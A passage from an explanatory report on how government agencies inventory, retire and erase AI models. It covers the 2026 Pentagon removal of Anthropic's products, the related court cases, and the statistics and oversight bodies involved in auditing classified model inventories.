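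Suppliers can also retire models while a contract is running. The June draft required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing a model, and to provide access to the successor during an evaluation period. Thirty days is enough for a short test but not for the months of testing the Pentagon has given some AI products. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists exit planning and notices of model changes among the subjects of the final clause.

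If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that this payment is capped at 25% of the affected order. If removal cost $800,000 on a $2 million order, the supplier would owe at most $500,000 and the agency would have to pay the other $300,000.

### Developers' own archives

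Some developers keep old weights themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it withdraws. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

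Anthropic's promise to preserve models does not clearly cover government ones. Claude Gov is not publicly released, and "internal use" presumably means use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic may well preserve Claude Gov anyway, but an agency shouldn't rely on that without a written assurance. A version that an agency fine-tunes in its own enclave seems to fall outside the promise altogether, since Anthropic might never have a copy.

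The promise also doesn't oblige Anthropic to restore an agency's access to its old model. Anthropic usually shuts older models down because the cost of running them rises roughly in line with their number. It kept Opus 3 available as an exception, but The Decoder reports that it has made no similar commitment for future models. An agency that may need to return to an earlier version of a hosted model has to negotiate for that separately.

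In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the company's promise to keep its model weights but objects that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for somebody else to take over the weights if it closes. This matters to agencies because a supplier's collapse is one of the times they would most need an old model.

The developer's promise to keep the weights doesn't stop agencies from destroying their own copies. If anything, it makes destroying a copy of a publicly released original less drastic, because the developer will still have one.

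### The closure of NIPRGPT

NIPRGPT was an experimental chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory opened in 2024 on the Pentagon's unclassified network. It was an IL5 system with an authorization to operate, and more than 700,000 people used it. The Air Force had planned to close it in 2026. But after GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, the Air Force told staff that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December, when its contract ended.

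Users of NIPRGPT, the Air Force's generative AI platform, had three weeks to move their work. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that they would lose their chat histories and workspaces, and that uploaded files would not transfer to GenAI.mil automatically. The Air Force provided no export tool, but told users to export or recreate any critical content held only in NIPRGPT and store it in an official repository.

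This left individual users to decide what was worth saving. They were probably the only people who could do so quickly, because the platform encrypted each workspace and kept uploaded documents private unless their owner shared them, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). But someone on leave for those three weeks could have lost everything. The Air Force assumed that official products such as memos and slides were already in its repositories, which was reasonable as a rule but least likely to be true of unfinished work.

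The plan for the stored data was also late. In December, a spokesperson said the Air Force was still finalising it. ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December. The Air Force may have handled the stored data and the models' weights properly, but nothing public shows what happened to them.

### How erasure works

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index. The contents stay until the computer reuses the space, and recovery software can often find them. Solid-state drives spread new data across different memory cells to reduce wear, so writing over a file may leave the old contents in cells that the computer can no longer reach.

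The current US guidance is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, second revision, from September 2025. Sanitization means making the data infeasible to recover "for a given level of effort". Jetico, a company that sells erasure software, lists the three methods:

- *Clear* overwrites the data through the computer's normal commands. It protects against ordinary recovery software.
- *Purge* uses stronger techniques, often built into the drive, that should defeat a laboratory as well.
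- *Destroy* makes the disk itself unusable, for example by shredding or melting it.

NIST (2025) no longer gives detailed instructions for most techniques. It refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, the NSA's specifications, or a standard their own organisation has approved. It kept its advice on *cryptographic erase*, which is often the most practical way to erase a large encrypted backup. Staff destroy every copy of the key, which makes the encrypted weights unreadable, even on a tape in a distant warehouse. No existing computer could find a modern 256-bit key by trying every possibility.

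Cryptographic erase fails if the weights were ever stored unencrypted on the same disk, or if somebody has another copy of the key. It can also make other data unreadable if that data uses the same key. For example, the key to the invented agency's backup in Building 9 might also protect the payroll records. Staff should check what else uses a key before they destroy it, or give each archived model its own key from the start.

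For disks from secret and top secret networks, which NIST's guidance doesn't automatically cover, an agency should follow the NSA's specifications.

### The retirement procedure

In March the invented agency decides to retire all three versions affected by the bad supply records. Its inventory lists 16 copies, and the agency follows nine steps to retire them.

1. *Name the decision-maker.* One official decides what happens to every copy, after hearing from the records officer, the lawyers, and the contract and security staff. The usual failure is that each assumes another has checked for a legal hold. If the form requires a signed answer from each of them, a blank space shows who hasn't checked.

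2. *Freeze changes.* Nobody may fine-tune, copy or move the three versions. Staff also stop new backups of the weights and the automatic deletion of logs. Backup software that nobody reconfigured will keep making copies, which will appear in its own records the next morning.

3. *Move the users.* Fernhill's original still runs in the three main enclaves, so staff there can switch to it quickly. The ships have only the compressed version, and their crews must go back to the printed manuals for now. If the replacement is worse at some task, people will quietly carry on with the old model. The access logs will show this, and a telephone call to the remaining users will probably explain why.

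4. *Revoke the credentials.* The identity team cancels the accounts that query the models and those that the models use to reach other systems. Administrators keep their access, and the backup team keeps its key, until they have dealt with the copies. The model software is still running, so it can log each request it refuses. A program that everyone had forgotten will show up as a steady stream of refusals. After a theft, this step should come before moving the users.

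5. *Stop the service.* Administrators shut down the model software and take it off the list of programs that start automatically. If they forget the list, the model could return after the next power cut. Restarting the server on purpose shows whether they remembered.

6. *Locate every copy.* The descent fields lead to the 16 known copies. The copies most likely to be missing from the inventory are those that engineers made for a test, partly trained versions, backups of whole servers, and disks away for repair. Somebody who has not seen the list should scan for the weights and check the repair records. If they find a seventeenth copy, the inventory was wrong, and the agency should find out how that copy escaped it.

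7. *Erase or seal.* The agency seals one copy of each version and erases the others. Each sealed copy gets its own encryption key, and two people must agree before anyone uses it. The archive also holds the model's code, instructions and document library. The likeliest mistake is to store the key beside the archive, where a thief would find both. An inspector can find this by following the written instructions for opening the archive and noting where they lead.

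8. *Verify.* Someone who didn't do the erasing tries to recover the weights from the disks and compares the serial numbers of shredded disks with the inventory. They also open each sealed copy on an isolated machine, check its hash and ask it 20 questions from an old test. A copy can have the right hash and still fail to run because the archive lacks a piece of software.

9. *Keep the entry.* The status changes to "retired", but the hashes, dates, approvals and test results stay. If a forgotten copy turns up on a laptop in 2030, a scan can match its hash and show why the agency withdrew it. If somebody has deleted the entry, the laptop copy will look like an unknown model, and staff may even register it as a new one.

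| Version | Copies | Sealed | To erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned version | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Compressed version on the ships | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Version trained on secret reports | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 3 | 13 |

One of the two ships is at sea until May. Its crew can erase the two copies on board, but nobody independent can check the disks before the ship returns. Until then, the inventory should list those copies as "erased, not verified", and the retirement is not complete.

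The three sealed copies also need an end date. The version trained on secret reports has to stay in a secret archive, while the others can go in an unclassified one. Under the contract, Fernhill can require the agency to delete all three by 29 November 2027. If the helicopter investigation is still open then, or the records officer has found no schedule that allows the agency to destroy the copies, the agency will have to ask Fernhill for more time. The agency could have settled this more easily before signing the contract.

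## Removing one supplier's models from the Pentagon, 2026

The invented agency knew where its 16 copies were before it began to retire them. The Pentagon took on a harder job in 2026, when it set out to remove every product of one supplier, Anthropic, from its own networks and from its contractors' work on defence contracts. Nobody has published a count of the Claude deployments it had at the start. But memos, court papers and lawyers' advice to contractors show much of how the search went, and why outsiders still can't tell when it ended.

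### The dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance lawmakers had not foreseen. The Pentagon maintained that private vendors can't dictate how the military uses technology it has acquired, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). The Pentagon also argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal or against policy. The talks broke down in late February 2026.

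### Memos and deadlines

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth allowed six months to move to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The department later accepted roughly that limit.

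Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, turned the announcement into an order on 6 March. Her memo gave the whole department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant an exemption. To get one, an office had to show that the work was critical to a mission and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for reducing the risk.

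Because one person grants every exemption, her office should have a full list of the deployments allowed to stay. The list would still miss any deployment nobody knew about, such as Claude hidden inside a product an office had bought, because that office would have had no reason to ask for an exemption.

On 2 April Davies issued a second memo, nearly identical to the first, and restarted the 180 days. This moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reported in July. The new memo also dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon hasn't explained why, but a judge had blocked one of the two legal designations behind the ban a week earlier, so lawyers probably influenced the new wording.

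The old wording was still in circulation in April, when General Atomics (2026), which makes military drones, wrote to its suppliers that the Pentagon had identified Claude as an unacceptable risk. The company may have been working from the March memo. It asked suppliers to review their orders and take "appropriate measures, as needed", leaving them to work out what those were, and added that the letter did not authorise anyone to depart from an order's terms.

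| Date | Step | Date for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's announcement | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies's first memo | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies's second memo | 29 September |
| 21 May | Air Force order | 29 September, across the department |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | 1 September, after reporting any use by 1 August |

The Air Force took 49 days to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory notified contractors another 49 days later, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. A contractor who first heard on 9 July had 23 days to find every use of Claude and 31 more to remove it, although the laboratory had apparently told some contractors earlier. The laboratory wanted contractors to finish four weeks before the department's deadline to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

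### What contractors had to find

The laboratory asked about all "products or services provided by Anthropic". A contractor could easily check whether it paid Anthropic for anything, but checking whether any of its suppliers did was much harder because, as Breaking Defense points out, software companies often subcontract to one another. In March, Taft had already told its clients to look inside the online services, programming tools and AI assistants they bought from others.

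Suppose a contractor uses a scheduling program. The program's maker buys a summarising feature from another company, which sends the text to Claude. The contractor has a contract only with the program's maker, which may have to ask its own supplier whether the program uses Claude.

Products made with Claude's help raise a different problem. The court found that contractors supply the government with software they created using Anthropic's technology to varying degrees. A program that Claude helped write doesn't contain Claude, so a search for the model wouldn't find the program and removing the model wouldn't affect it. But Taft warned that companies might need to disclose or undo the use of Claude in preparing software for defence contracts. Few companies are likely to have recorded which lines a model wrote, and the Pentagon's instruction on recording the models used to make software took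 effect too late to help, in September.

Contractors also couldn't be sure what counted. The law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes requests whose scope, wording and deadlines differed between agencies, and even between offices of the same agency. Some offices wanted only a ticked box. One form was so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors, so a company that supplied several of them could get a few different forms in one week.

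This example shows why the scope matters. An invented company makes aircraft parts and uses Claude for three things. The columns show what it would have to report under a narrow, a medium and a broad form.

| Use of Claude | Use in performing the contract | Use on systems that support defence work | Any use in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software for the Air Force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
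| Checking the payroll for all staff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing advertisements aimed at airlines | No | No | Yes |
| Uses to report | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three totals would be truthful, but if the Pentagon added up answers from hundreds of companies that used different forms, the sum would mean very little.

A wrong answer could also have legal consequences. Many of the longer questionnaires ended with a certification that cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the federal government. An honest mistake isn't a crime under that law, but some large contractors asked their subcontractors to certify that they had verified the absence of Anthropic products through a "comprehensive audit" of their own systems and their suppliers. A company that signed this after sending a few emails would be in trouble if Claude was found later.

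Even a careful company could certify something untrue. Suppose it uses 40 software products and asks the maker of each whether the product uses Claude, and every maker says no. If each answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the certification would more likely than not be false.

Mayer Brown therefore advised contractors to certify no more than they had checked, and to name the contract, the product and the limits of their search. This is sound advice for a company, but it leaves the government with many narrow answers that it can't combine. The firm also recommended sorting uses into three categories: part of a defence contract, in business systems that support federal work, and purely commercial. If the Pentagon had put these categories on a single form for everyone, it would have got a much more useful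 list.

The contracts were also inconsistent. The standard clause under the law still in force required contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" and report any covered use within three business days of finding it, which sounds much less demanding than a comprehensive audit. Some of the contracts in question didn't contain the clause, so it was unclear whether the companies had to answer.

Contractors did have one incentive to disclose fully. A contractor that could document the extra labour or delay caused by removing Claude might be able to claim the cost from the government, but it could hardly do so without saying where it had used Claude.

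### Conflicting accounts of the end

On 10 September, 19 days before the deadline, Emil Michael estimated that the move was "about 90%" complete. He also told Vincent and other reporters that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would be finished by the end of the month.

Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, describes the 90% as a share of the department's classified AI workload. That is more specific than Michael's own words, but "workload" could still mean requests, computing time or tasks. If the ten busiest of 100 deployments handled 90% of the requests, moving those ten would move 90% of the workload by that measure and leave 90 deployments still to move.

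On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A department spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. But several people had told the BBC that the department was using Claude as recently as the week before, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. The BBC's report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline carried, also cites several sources who said Claude was embedded in Maven.

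This seems to contradict Michael flatly, though the contradiction is less certain for Maven. The report dates the department's use of Claude to the previous week, but doesn't make clear whether the use in Maven was equally recent. The sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have been describing what they saw in the summer. Michael was defending a policy he had helped to make and had good reason to present the move as nearly complete.

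Both accounts could also be true. Palantir might have switched Maven's standard features to ChatGPT and Grok while one command kept a Claude tool under an exemption. Or the remaining 10% of the Pentagon's classified AI work might have been mostly outside Maven, in the research and analysis that the sources mentioned. Claude could have seemed widely used to people doing that work.

The 5 October date doesn't show that the Pentagon missed its deadline, because the official was answering a question from the BBC and the department could have finished a week earlier without announcing it. The BBC called the reason for the delay unclear because it was counting from Hegseth's original date in late August. Davies's April memo explains most of the difference.

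On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he answered, nor for supply chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's copy of an article about the interview, so it deserves some caution. If the quotation is accurate, Michael did not rule out other uses, which the October statement appears to exclude. He may also have been speaking loosely on live television.

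One possible exception is Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing security flaws in software. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. In August, the court noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, and one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

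The routes for accessing Claude have also kept changing. By 1 December Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud to vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The article does not mention any Pentagon team. If one signed up, the department would have Claude again, and the removal order's paperwork from the spring would not show the new route.

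### Records that would settle the matter

Ordinary inventory records could test each of these statements.

| Statement | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Michael, 10 September: about 90% had moved | A list of Claude deployments on 27 February, with the date each one closed |
| Michael, 10 September: all Maven work had moved months earlier | Maven's access logs, with the last request to Claude on each network |
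| BBC's sources: the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October | That week's access logs from every platform that offered Claude |
| Department, 5 October: use had ceased | Later access logs, and any exemptions still in force |
| Michael, 20 November: no use for "war activities" | The recorded purpose of every deployment still open |

None of these records is public. Some of them must exist, since Palantir could hardly run Maven without knowing which model handles its requests, and anyone with an exemption had to apply to Davies in writing. The list for 27 February is less certain to exist. Calculating a figure of 90% would require a total, but Michael said "I'd say about 90%", which could have been an estimate from a briefing.

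Anthropic couldn't settle the question either, because it can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. Palantir and the cloud company that hosted Claude are probably the best-informed companies, but they have a commercial interest in keeping the Pentagon as a large customer.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the logs but a weaker reason to withhold totals, because an adversary would learn little from them. The Pentagon could say, for example, that it had 60 deployments in February, had closed 57 and had exempted three, without naming a network or a mission.

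Even complete logs would only show that people had stopped using Claude. Davies ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products, but the official statements since September mention only moving work and ceasing use, not deleting weights or backups. Any cloud company that hosted the model may have already deleted the files or may still have them.

### The courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. On 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ran out, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand and had broken the law it relied on. But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers, so even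 a complete victory for Anthropic would not have obliged the department to keep using Claude.

The other designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, saying it did not want judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

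In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" until it presumptively covered every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

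By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that, for now, contractors who use Claude on defence work remain exposed.

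The litigation gave contractors a reason to record what they removed. In July Breaking Defense noted that a judge could make agencies and contractors reverse much of the removal. A company that had recorded each product, its version and the system it came from could then restore Claude fairly quickly, without having to reconstruct its old setup from memory.

### What an inventory could have saved

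The Pentagon initially had nothing to switch to on its classified networks, so poor records do not explain all of the 220 days between Hegseth's announcement and the department's statement. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on those networks, and CBS News reported the same. OpenAI signed a deal within hours of the ban, but the Pentagon did not announce its agreements with a wider group of companies until 1 May, 63 days after Hegseth's announcement. It then had to install and test the replacements.

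The timing was also bad, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the announcement. In March Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, using AI for analysis that used to take days. Even a commander with a complete list of Claude deployments might have refused to change the software during those operations. A former senior official told the BBC of concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

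A rough calculation shows how much time a better inventory could have saved. Suppose the department needed 63 days to get replacements and another 90 to test and install them. If it finished searching for Claude within the first 63 days, the whole job took 153 days, and a perfect inventory would have saved no time. If the search took 120 days and testing had to wait for it, the job took 210 days, and a perfect inventory would have saved 57. The real figures are unknown, and in practice offices could start testing before the search was over, which would make the saving smaller.

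Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the long removal showed such models are not "plug and play". She thought Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly. This is plausible, but if Michael was right that Maven moved months before September, something else delayed the final removals. The cause could equally have been scattered small deployments that took a long time to find or a few exempted systems that everybody knew about.

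The evidence is stronger for contractors. Their lawyers were describing forms they had seen, and the trouble they describe arose because contractors did not know what was inside other firms' products, which a current bill of materials would have shown. But the lawyers were advertising their services, so they may have made the confusion sound somewhat worse than it was.

The Pentagon could probably have gained most from an inventory before the dispute began. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that defence leaders were shocked to realise how much they depended on Anthropic. Michael later told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. A list of classified deployments and their suppliers would have had Anthropic in every row. Anyone who read it in 2025 could have asked what the department would do if Anthropic became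 unavailable.

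## Checking that the inventory is right

A list of the Pentagon's classified models would have helped in February 2026 only if it had included nearly all of them and its entries had been correct. An agency can test its own inventory for both with four measures. The table gives results for an invented agency with 600 entries and the 900 credentials from the earlier example.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
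|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Deployments found independently that have a current entry ÷ all deployments found independently | 41 ÷ 50 = 82% |
| Accuracy | Checked entries without a material error ÷ all checked entries | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% |
| Age | Today's date − date of last verification | Median 70 days, longest 410 days |
| Credential coverage | Live credentials tied to a current entry ÷ all live credentials connected with models | 810 ÷ 900 = 90% |

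The completeness figure is meaningful only if people searched for deployments without using the inventory, just as the two searches for untracked models had to be independent.

A material error is one that could lead somebody to do the wrong thing, such as a wrong hash, network or classification, or a listed owner who has left. An entry for something that isn't AI is also a material error, but a misspelt job title isn't. GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in Homeland Security's AI inventory "did not have the characteristics of AI", according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'* (2024). Two entries are too few to judge the rest of the inventory by.

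An entry's age is the time since somebody last compared it with the facts. An owner clicking "confirm" without checking does not reset it. Software that recomputes hashes every night can keep the location fields up to date even if nobody has checked the owner's name for three years, so the location fields and the owner's name need separate dates for when they were last checked.

Credential coverage weights every credential equally. If 30 of the 900 give access to model weights and six of those don't match a current entry, coverage is only 80% for the credentials that matter most. The agency should report that figure separately.

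### Sixty entries without an error

The 100% accuracy figure comes from an audit. The auditors number all 600 entries, have a computer pick 60 at random, and find no errors when they compare each of the 60 with the actual server, contract and owner.

Some of the other 540 entries could still be wrong. If 5% of all entries had errors, the chance that all 60 sampled entries were right would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A clean sample would be even less likely at a higher error rate. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the entries are wrong, but that could still be nearly 30 entries.

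In a very large inventory, the auditors would have to check about 300 entries and find no errors to bring the limit down to 1%. If they had found three errors in the 60, their best estimate would be 5%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%.

A random sample can also miss a small group of important entries. If 20 of the 600 entries are for top secret networks, a random sample of 60 has about a 12% chance of including none of them. The auditors should check all 20 and take a separate sample from the rest.

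Auditors sometimes choose cases by judgement instead. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general, who audits the department independently of its managers, did this for *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA OIG, 2026). The inspector general picked eight of the department's 82 operational AI uses because their descriptions suggested that they might be high-impact. The department had not performed or documented the required reviews. Choosing the most worrying cases is a good way to find a problem quickly, but it can't show how common the problem is among the other 74.

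### Testing in both directions

Everything the auditors checked came from the list, so the 60 clean entries don't show whether any models are missing from it. An inventory that omitted half the agency's deployments could produce the same result.

They therefore also have to start from the network and check what they find against the inventory. Suppose they pick 40 servers at random and find 50 deployments on them, of which 41 have current entries in the inventory. This gives the 82% for completeness. If all 600 entries are for real deployments and make up 82% of the total, about 130 deployments are missing. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 270.

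Auditors who start only from the servers on the network would miss the opposite mistake, an entry left open after somebody switched off the deployment. After a theft, investigators might spend days looking for that deployment's files without knowing whether somebody had deleted or stolen them.

The auditors should save a copy of the inventory before they announce the audit. Otherwise staff can add missing entries just before it starts, and the completeness figure will reflect that preparation rather than the inventory's usual state. For the same reason, the auditors themselves should choose which servers to check.

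Comparing two existing lists is an easier test, but it misses any model that is on neither list. The US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (OIG) compared the department's AI inventory with the system that holds its security records. Of the 82 AI uses in the inventory, 73 were missing from the security system and had started without an authorization to operate. Two of the other nine lacked some of the required documents. The OIG concluded that nobody could verify the inventory as complete and accurate, because the department relied entirely on the owners of AI uses to report them once a year.

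Inventories of physical equipment have problems too. The NSA keeps central records of equipment for securing communications, under audit rules set by the Committee on National Security Systems. Not all of its accounts complied with those rules, according to NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The public summary does not show how serious the lapses were.

### Who can check a classified inventory

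Internal auditors can usually start soonest because they already work in the organisation. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have an auditor general. But the Army's auditors answer to the Army's leaders, who may not welcome a finding that a fifth of their models are missing from the inventory.

An inspector general has more independence. The Inspector General Act gives these officials access to the people and materials they consider necessary, as the Pentagon's inspector general reminded the department in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). But the act also lets the defence secretary stop an audit that needs information about intelligence or sensitive operational plans, if national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress. The NSA's inspector general reported no attempts to interfere with the office's work in the six months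 to March 2025.

Each inspector general covers one department or agency, which makes models shared between agencies harder to check. The intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses a single AI tool, which another intelligence agency developed and vetted. The Justice Department's inspector general can examine how the DEA uses the tool, but the developer's records are outside the Justice Department. Inspectors general can address this problem by working together, as the Pentagon's and the NSA's have done.

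GAO works for Congress and can follow a model from one department to another. It can sue most agencies that withhold records, but not over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. To get those records, it depends largely on the agencies' cooperation.

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but also lets agencies take account of the need to protect exceptionally sensitive matters. The committees have few staff and can ask only about things they have some reason to suspect. They depend heavily on what agencies send them, which can be late. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the FBI and the DEA's intelligence office were due to give Congress a report on their AI work in June 2023, and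 that neither had done so 15 months later. The armed services committees, rather than the intelligence committees, oversee most military AI.

The committees may also have to ask for some records that would help them check an inventory. When an agency makes an exception to keep working with a company whose contracts NSPM-11 would otherwise end, the agency's head must report the exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The White House did not require agencies to tell Congress. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article on NSPM-11 that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. He wants Congress to keep paying close attention.

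In Canada, a single body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), reviews all national security work. In October 2025 it told ministers it was starting a review of how departments define, use and govern AI in this work (NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). It can see everything the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences. In its notice to ministers, NSIRA also mentioned system access and possible inspections of technical systems, so its reviewers could search the network for models missing from an inventory as well as check the ones listed. NSIRA does not appear to have published any results yet.

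| Who checks | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | What their own leaders allow | They work for the organisation they are checking |
| Inspectors general | People and materials they consider necessary | The defence secretary can stop some audits; each office covers one department or agency |
| GAO | Records across the government | Can't sue over designated intelligence activities |
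| Intelligence committees | Whatever they need to stay informed | Agencies can protect the most sensitive matters; few staff |
| NSIRA | All departmental information, possibly including the systems themselves | No Cabinet confidences; can recommend but not order |

### What recent audits examined

Congress required the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies to audit the agencies' AI work by December 2024. These audits were the best recent opportunity to test the agencies' inventories, but the law did not require that. The auditors had to examine whether the agencies were adopting AI promptly and in line with official guidance, whether they had carried out the law's other provisions, and what was holding them back.

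The auditors therefore spent much of their effort on legal requirements. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) covers 13 of them, two of which were mainly the Energy Department's responsibility. Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025), which covers the Treasury's intelligence office, relied on interviews and documents. Interviews can establish that an office's managers know of no AI, but auditors would have to look at its computers to find an untracked model.

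DOJ OIG published the most detailed account of an inventory. In 2024 the FBI was preparing its first list to include AI on national security systems. It asked staff in March about software that recognises objects or people in images, and in August about all other AI. In November it sent OMB's questionnaire to those who had replied. The auditors approved of this effort but issued their report in the month the FBI expected to finish, so they couldn't test the completed list. All three steps relied on staff reporting what they had, a weakness that inspectors later criticised at the Department of Agriculture.

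The public versions of other audits contain very little. The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general made ten recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025), but the public version is a one-paragraph summary that discloses none of them. The NSA inspector general's summary covers the AI findings in a single sentence, which states that the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight.

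Some of the most relevant reports are classified. One is DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The inspector general's Freedom of Information Act reading room has a copy, presumably with the secret parts removed. Another classified report is a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven. Inspectors completed it on 10 February 2026, 17 days before Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. The report may show whether the agency knew which models Maven was using.

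In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began following up on open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the one on Maven. The oldest report dates from August 2023, so some recommendations had been open for nearly three years. Another recent audit examined Advana, a Pentagon data platform that draws on 437 systems. MeriTalk reports that the auditors found the department's AI office had not put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems. The audit at least shows that the inspector general's staff can check technical details as well as policies.

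### Secrecy and publication

Publishing a full inventory would help an enemy choose what to attack. If the enemy learned that a command used a particular version of a model with published weights, it could download the same version and experiment on it in private. The forbidden uses and test results would show it which weaknesses to try first. In the earlier example, the ships' entries would reveal that their model was unreliable about one type of helicopter.

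But people can't challenge records they don't know exist. If a model wrongly labels a traveller as a suspect, the traveller may never learn that a model was involved. By contrast, the White House published NSPM-11, so EPIC could object that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the protections also cover noncitizens.

The same conflict arose in Canada in 2024, when a federal advisory group urged the country's security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their present and planned uses of AI. Two intelligence agencies agreed that transparency was important but said their security duties limited what they could disclose, according to the news site CJME. Both sides have a point, but there are options between publishing detailed descriptions and publishing nothing.

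One compromise is to split the inventory. Each secret compartment keeps its full entries and gives a central office only the hashes of its models and their base versions, along with a telephone number. If somebody discovers a fault in a version, the central office can look up the hash and call the right people. A thief who broke into the office would learn which models the agency had, but not where they were or what they were for. But the office can't tell whether a compartment has left something out, so auditors still have to visit each one.

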